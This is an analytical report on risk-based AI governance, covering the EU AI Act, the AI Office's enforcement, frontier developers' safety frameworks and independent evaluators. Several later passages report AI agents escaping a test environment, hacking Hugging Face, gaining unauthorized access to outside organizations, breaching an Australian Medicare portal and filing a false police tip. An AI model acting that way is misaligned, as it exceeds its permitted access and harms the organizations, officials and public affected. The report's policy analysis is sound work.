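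Ebers thinks it is a mistake to place violations of rights on a scale from trivial to serious, because an act either violates a right or it does not. He goes too far, since courts regularly ask whether an interference with a right was proportionate. But courts ask this about a particular person who can argue back, while a provider makes the assessment before the product is on sale, for people it will never meet.

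The Act also contains more language about risk than calculation of it. The Commission can add a use to Annex III if that use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. Legislators gave the Commission criteria to consider, but no method for comparing a wrongly refused loan with a wrongly refused asylum claim. European food inspectors likewise adopted the terms of risk-based inspection while largely continuing to work as before. One sign of risk colonization is clearly present in the Act, one is mostly absent and one is unknown, so the Act does not meet the test.

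### Ebers's repairs

Ebers supports risk-based regulation and thinks officials can fix much of the Act using powers it already gives them. The Commission could use evidence to revise the high-risk list and the conditions for exemption. It could weigh a system's benefits as a separate criterion, whereas the Act mostly considers harms. It could also replace the computing threshold with better measures of what a model can do, and issue guidelines that set lighter requirements for predictable software than for systems that learn from data.

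His example of a missing trade-off comes from medicine. An opaque system may diagnose patients more accurately than one whose reasoning doctors can follow. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer show that such a benefit outweighs the risk, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, supported the paper, though Ebers states that the views are his own. Most of his proposed changes would reduce companies' duties, but he also complains that the Act leaves out military AI and most rules for self-driving vehicles, which are among the most dangerous uses. A larger problem is that his proposals conflict with each other, because if violations of rights cannot be measured on a scale, the Commission cannot weigh them against economic benefits either.

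The Digital Omnibus has since made some corrections of this kind. Ebers had named machinery as a field where companies faced duplicate rules, and legislators moved it from the Act's main requirements to machinery law. They also narrowed the term "safety component" so that a feature meant only for convenience does not make a product high-risk. These changes reduce duplication and cost, but they do not supply the missing evidence for the lists. An agency worried about its own exposure would have good reason to want that evidence, because it would struggle to explain and defend the lists without it.

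### Risk as a way to build a market

The strongest rival explanation comes from Regine Paul, a political scientist who had earlier studied German workplace safety with Huber. In *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, Paul (2024) argues that two standard accounts, rational problem-solving and an organization's search for legitimacy, do not fully explain why the Commission chose a risk-based approach. In her view, the Commission used risk to impose order on an uncertain field and to build a common European market for AI. It could ban a few uses on moral grounds, promise tight control of high-risk uses, and market the rest as AI that could be trusted worldwide.

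Regine Paul analysed policy documents and interviewed experts from the European Commission and its High-Level Expert Group on AI, according to the University of Bergen's announcement of her work, *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act*. On its *AI Act* page, the Commission still presents the law as one that addresses the risks of AI and "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

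The timing also supports Paul's argument, because in 2021 the Commission had no AI regulator and no record of failed AI supervision to account for. Its proposal also left most enforcement to the member states. Under the theory, it therefore had a weaker motive for risk-based regulation than the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces its own rules.

The EU may also have chosen risk tiers for legal reasons that have little to do with blame. Ebers explains that the EU has no general power to harmonize the protection of human rights, but it can remove barriers to trade, and its laws must be proportionate. Risk tiers fit these limits because they regulate AI as a product and leave low-risk products alone.

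However, Paul's method may understate institutional risk, because officials are more likely to tell an interviewer that they want European companies to succeed than that they fear blame. The two motives can also coincide. A label of trustworthy AI loses its value after a scandal, so a Commission that wants to promote the label has to protect the reputation of its rules. Paul's claim that legitimacy does not *fully* explain the choice is consistent with both motives playing a part.

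### The delay of 2026

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) to amend the Act. The final version took effect on 27 July 2026, postponing the duties for listed uses by sixteen months and those for regulated products by a year.

Legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. First, the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for certifying products. Second, they said that keeping to the original dates would have raised costs too much. According to the European Parliament briefing, the European standards bodies had already missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August when the Commission proposed the delay. By October 2026 they had published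 one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Lack of capacity therefore explains the delay best. Concern about competitiveness also contributed, since the amendment cuts paperwork for smaller companies and its preamble refers to enabling innovation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding, judges the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Institutional risk could also explain why regulators would want more time, because the delay spared new authorities from judging companies without agreed standards and then defending those judgements. But an authority that simply was not ready would have wanted the same delay, so the delay is poor evidence of a wish to avoid blame.

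### The AI Office

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The office soon began to use these powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies. Questioning so many companies within about a month of the powers taking effect looks like ordinary supervision, and it shows that the office had enough staff at least to send the requests.

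The AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to interpret. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the office's response. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays that story, the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

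A regulator would have asked these questions whether it cared only about public safety or only about its reputation. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman had said in September it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". The remark puts the responsibility on the companies, which is convenient for the Commission, but the companies did run the tests. Competitiveness explains little here, except that questioning two American companies does not hurt European ones.

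National authorities have no comparable record on high-risk systems, because the duties they will enforce do not apply yet. Meanwhile, the AI Office's workload has grown, because the European Union amendment gave it sole charge of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The preamble calls on the Commission to provide "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" but sets no figure.

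Under the amendment, the office should also reply within four months when a national authority asks it to act against a system under its sole supervision, and give reasons if it declines. It must also publish its decisions on breaches and fines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, on its enforcement work. Rothstein expects regulators to start describing their own failures as risks under these conditions. The office now both writes guidance and enforces the rules, so the theory applies to it better than to the Commission that proposed the Act in 2021. Its reasons for declining cases will be useful evidence, especially if it begins to turn down serious complaints by arguing that some harm from AI is acceptable.

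## Safety frameworks at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading ones publish safety frameworks, which state what model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Risk colonization is a theory about regulators. Regulators oversee developers, but developers also do some of a regulator's work, because they write their own safety rules, test their models against them and decide whether the models pass.

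Unlike a regulator such as the Health and Safety Executive, a developer can also earn revenue by tolerating a danger and releasing a model sooner. It may loosen a rule because it fears blame, wants the money or sincerely believes that the rule was wrong, but only the fear of blame would support the theory.

Michael Power had already applied part of the argument to organizations that are not regulators. In *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity*, Power, Scheytt and colleagues (2009) argued that outside bodies create reputational risk for organizations by evaluating and ranking them. Their case was English universities, which changed their practices in response to rankings and became more defensive and legalistic. Universities are not regulators, so an organization can develop these habits simply because it fears outside evaluation. Applying this to AI developers is this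 report's own inference. The comparison is limited because ranking agencies choose the criteria for judging universities, whereas AI developers write the criteria in their own safety frameworks.

### Three frameworks

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that general promise when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies more on published safety goals and on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models.

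OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. An internal body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind can release a model widely, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

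Anthropic publishes a log of revisions to its safety framework (Anthropic 2026), so readers can check whether it has redefined failures as tolerated risks, one of the three signs of risk colonization. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished some evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying this would prevent rushed testing. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Theft by one of the newly excluded insiders might previously have shown that Anthropic had failed to meet its standard, but it would not under the new wording.

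This is evidence of the first sign, but weak evidence that fear of blame caused it. Tighter controls on staff slow research, so a company that cared only about speed would have made the same change. Anthropic also published both changes, so critics can find them.

### One model, from threshold to publication

In August 2026, OpenAI applied its framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability, which it calls Critical.

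A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A published threshold protects the public because outsiders can hold the company to it. It also protects the company, because harm outside the tracked categories does not violate the framework. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so most of the harm AI does today is too small to count as severe.

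OpenAI tested Astra over several days and consulted experts. Acting when it "cannot rule out" a danger protects the public, since missing a dangerous capability could do far more harm than a false alarm. It also protects OpenAI from the accusation that it declared a dangerous model safe. But OpenAI runs the tests itself, and the results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic said in February that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had reached its own threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

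A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. Having the model refuse dangerous requests mainly protects potential victims of an attack. Securing it against theft also protects them, because a thief could use it to attack others, and it keeps OpenAI from losing one of its most valuable assets.

**Residual risk and release.** An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The leaders must give reasons in a written record, which they can cite later if something goes wrong. Their interests differ most from the public's when they decide on release, because the company collects the revenue while outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. By October OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

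OpenAI announced its finding the morning after reaching it, before releasing the model. The announcement gave people who defend computer systems some warning. It also gave OpenAI a record of candour and advertised a powerful product.

### When a rival releases first

British regulators can respond to criticism of a lapse by tightening a rule for every firm they oversee, but an AI developer can bind only itself. OpenAI's framework therefore allows it to lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported the clause when OpenAI introduced it. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that a competitor has released such a model, find that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its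 safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

A hypothetical example shows the clause's logic and its weakness. Suppose 100 attackers want help from an AI model, and a rival's unprotected model is available. If OpenAI refuses them, 90 will use the rival's model and 10 will give up. OpenAI can truthfully say that dropping its safeguards would add only 10 attacks. But if it drops them, the rival can make the same argument against restoring its own, since 90 attackers would then switch to OpenAI. This method attributes only 10 attacks to each company, although all 100 attackers get help and the two companies together could have stopped them.

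OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than its rival, so it cannot drop every safeguard, but it could still fall almost to the level of its most careless competitor. The requirement to acknowledge the change is more useful, because customers and governments can then object.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers both absolute risk and marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic adds given that other developers exist. ConductAtlas reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts similar ones. This is true, but developers could use it as an excuse to do less.

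Competition explains OpenAI's clause better than fear of blame does. The clause also gives the company some protection from blame, because it can permit a release that would otherwise have broken the company's rules.

### What the law turned into a duty

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

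SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety framework but lets it decide most of what the framework promises. If a developer sets a specific threshold, the attorney general can enforce it, while a promise to "take appropriate measures" carries much less risk for the developer. Power described university teachers who wrote bland references for a similar reason. SB 53 could therefore make frameworks vaguer, though public pressure for detail works against this.

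In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to the new rules with a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Separating the two documents makes the company's legal duties easier to find, but it may also help the company drop its voluntary promises.

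Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties for models with systemic risk. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to define acceptable risk in advance, justify their criteria and hold back any model that doesn't meet them. They also give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, without the redactions allowed in public versions. The company still makes the initial judgment about residual risk, but officials can read its reasons and challenge them.

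### Who controls the evaluators' reports

Outside evaluators can check whether a developer follows its framework, but only if they can publish what they find. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). Another source said that information a company considers secret can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

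Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were getting employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its assessors |
|---|---|---|
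| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Limited to an agreed scope for each organization |
| Control over timing | No veto over publication | OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Narrow redactions of sensitive information | Redactions of confidential information |

Anthropic's terms are better on access and timing, but OpenAI's contain one useful limit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

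The scope of an outside assessment matters as much as the right to publish. A narrow scope can protect a company more thoroughly than redactions can, because evaluators never see what they would have wanted to publish. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR's first alignment assessment covers a single large training run. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said that the programme fell far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. By December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

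METR's published reviews show how Anthropic has used its powers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. A company that controlled its evaluators mainly to avoid embarrassment would have had reason to resist the second judgment.

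The terms of the November review still allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, so Anthropic decides how narrow the redactions are. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, asked about redactions in another METR report, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White refused to give the committee the full text and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The redactions protect Anthropic's business. They may also protect the public by slowing a dangerous race, but the committee cannot check this without the information Anthropic is withholding.

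Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the more basic objection that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR has acknowledged, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. This objection also applies to OpenAI's assessors. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a secondary risk of its own, much like the auditors in Power's lecture who depended on their clients. METR has been willing to disagree in public, which suggests that the pressure has not silenced it, but the pressure remains.

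### Disclosing failures

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, that it had earlier failed to notice, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, the company raised its rating of the danger from known chemical and biological weapons. It also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". As Rothstein's model predicts, formal accounting for risk made the company's record look worse. It also served the public by letting people outside the company learn about the gap.

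By October 16, OpenAI had also published accounts of 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

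Publishing cases helps researchers find patterns and makes the company look open, while a prompt warning lets an affected government close the weakness and check whose records the agent reached. OpenAI's publication of 19 cases therefore does not make up for three months in which Australian officials could not respond.

The delay alone does not show that OpenAI was protecting itself. The company may have found the breach late, or taken time to establish what the agent had done. Anthropic had a similar problem in July, when its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. An investigator looking for a motive would need to know when each company discovered the incident, who decided whom to tell, and whether it warned victims faster when publicity was unlikely.

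SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, but not breaches with minor effects.

### When reputation and liability make firms safer

A company that worries about its reputation may behave better. Fombrun, Gardberg and Barnett, in *Opportunity Platforms and Safety Nets*, argue that socially responsible spending helps companies build a good reputation, which gives managers a reason to fund it. Preventing accidents is often the cheapest way for an AI developer to avoid a scandal.

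This works if outsiders can discover the harm and trace it to the company. Suppose a developer loses 10 units of reputation if it admits an incident, 30 if it hides the incident and someone finds out, and nothing if no one does. On average, it loses less by hiding the incident whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. Evaluators who can publish freely raise that chance. Critics who punish a company as harshly for admitting an incident as for hiding one remove its incentive to be honest.

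Liability also works only if the company can pay for the damage. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. It saves society an average of $500 million a year, so it is worth buying. But a company worth $150 billion cannot lose more than that, so the safeguard saves its owners an average of only $75 million a year. They would be better off without it, even if courts always held the company responsible.

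Reputation and liability are therefore most useful against harms like the Medicare breach, which had an identifiable victim and a cost that OpenAI could afford, and least reliable against the catastrophes that developers wrote their frameworks to prevent.
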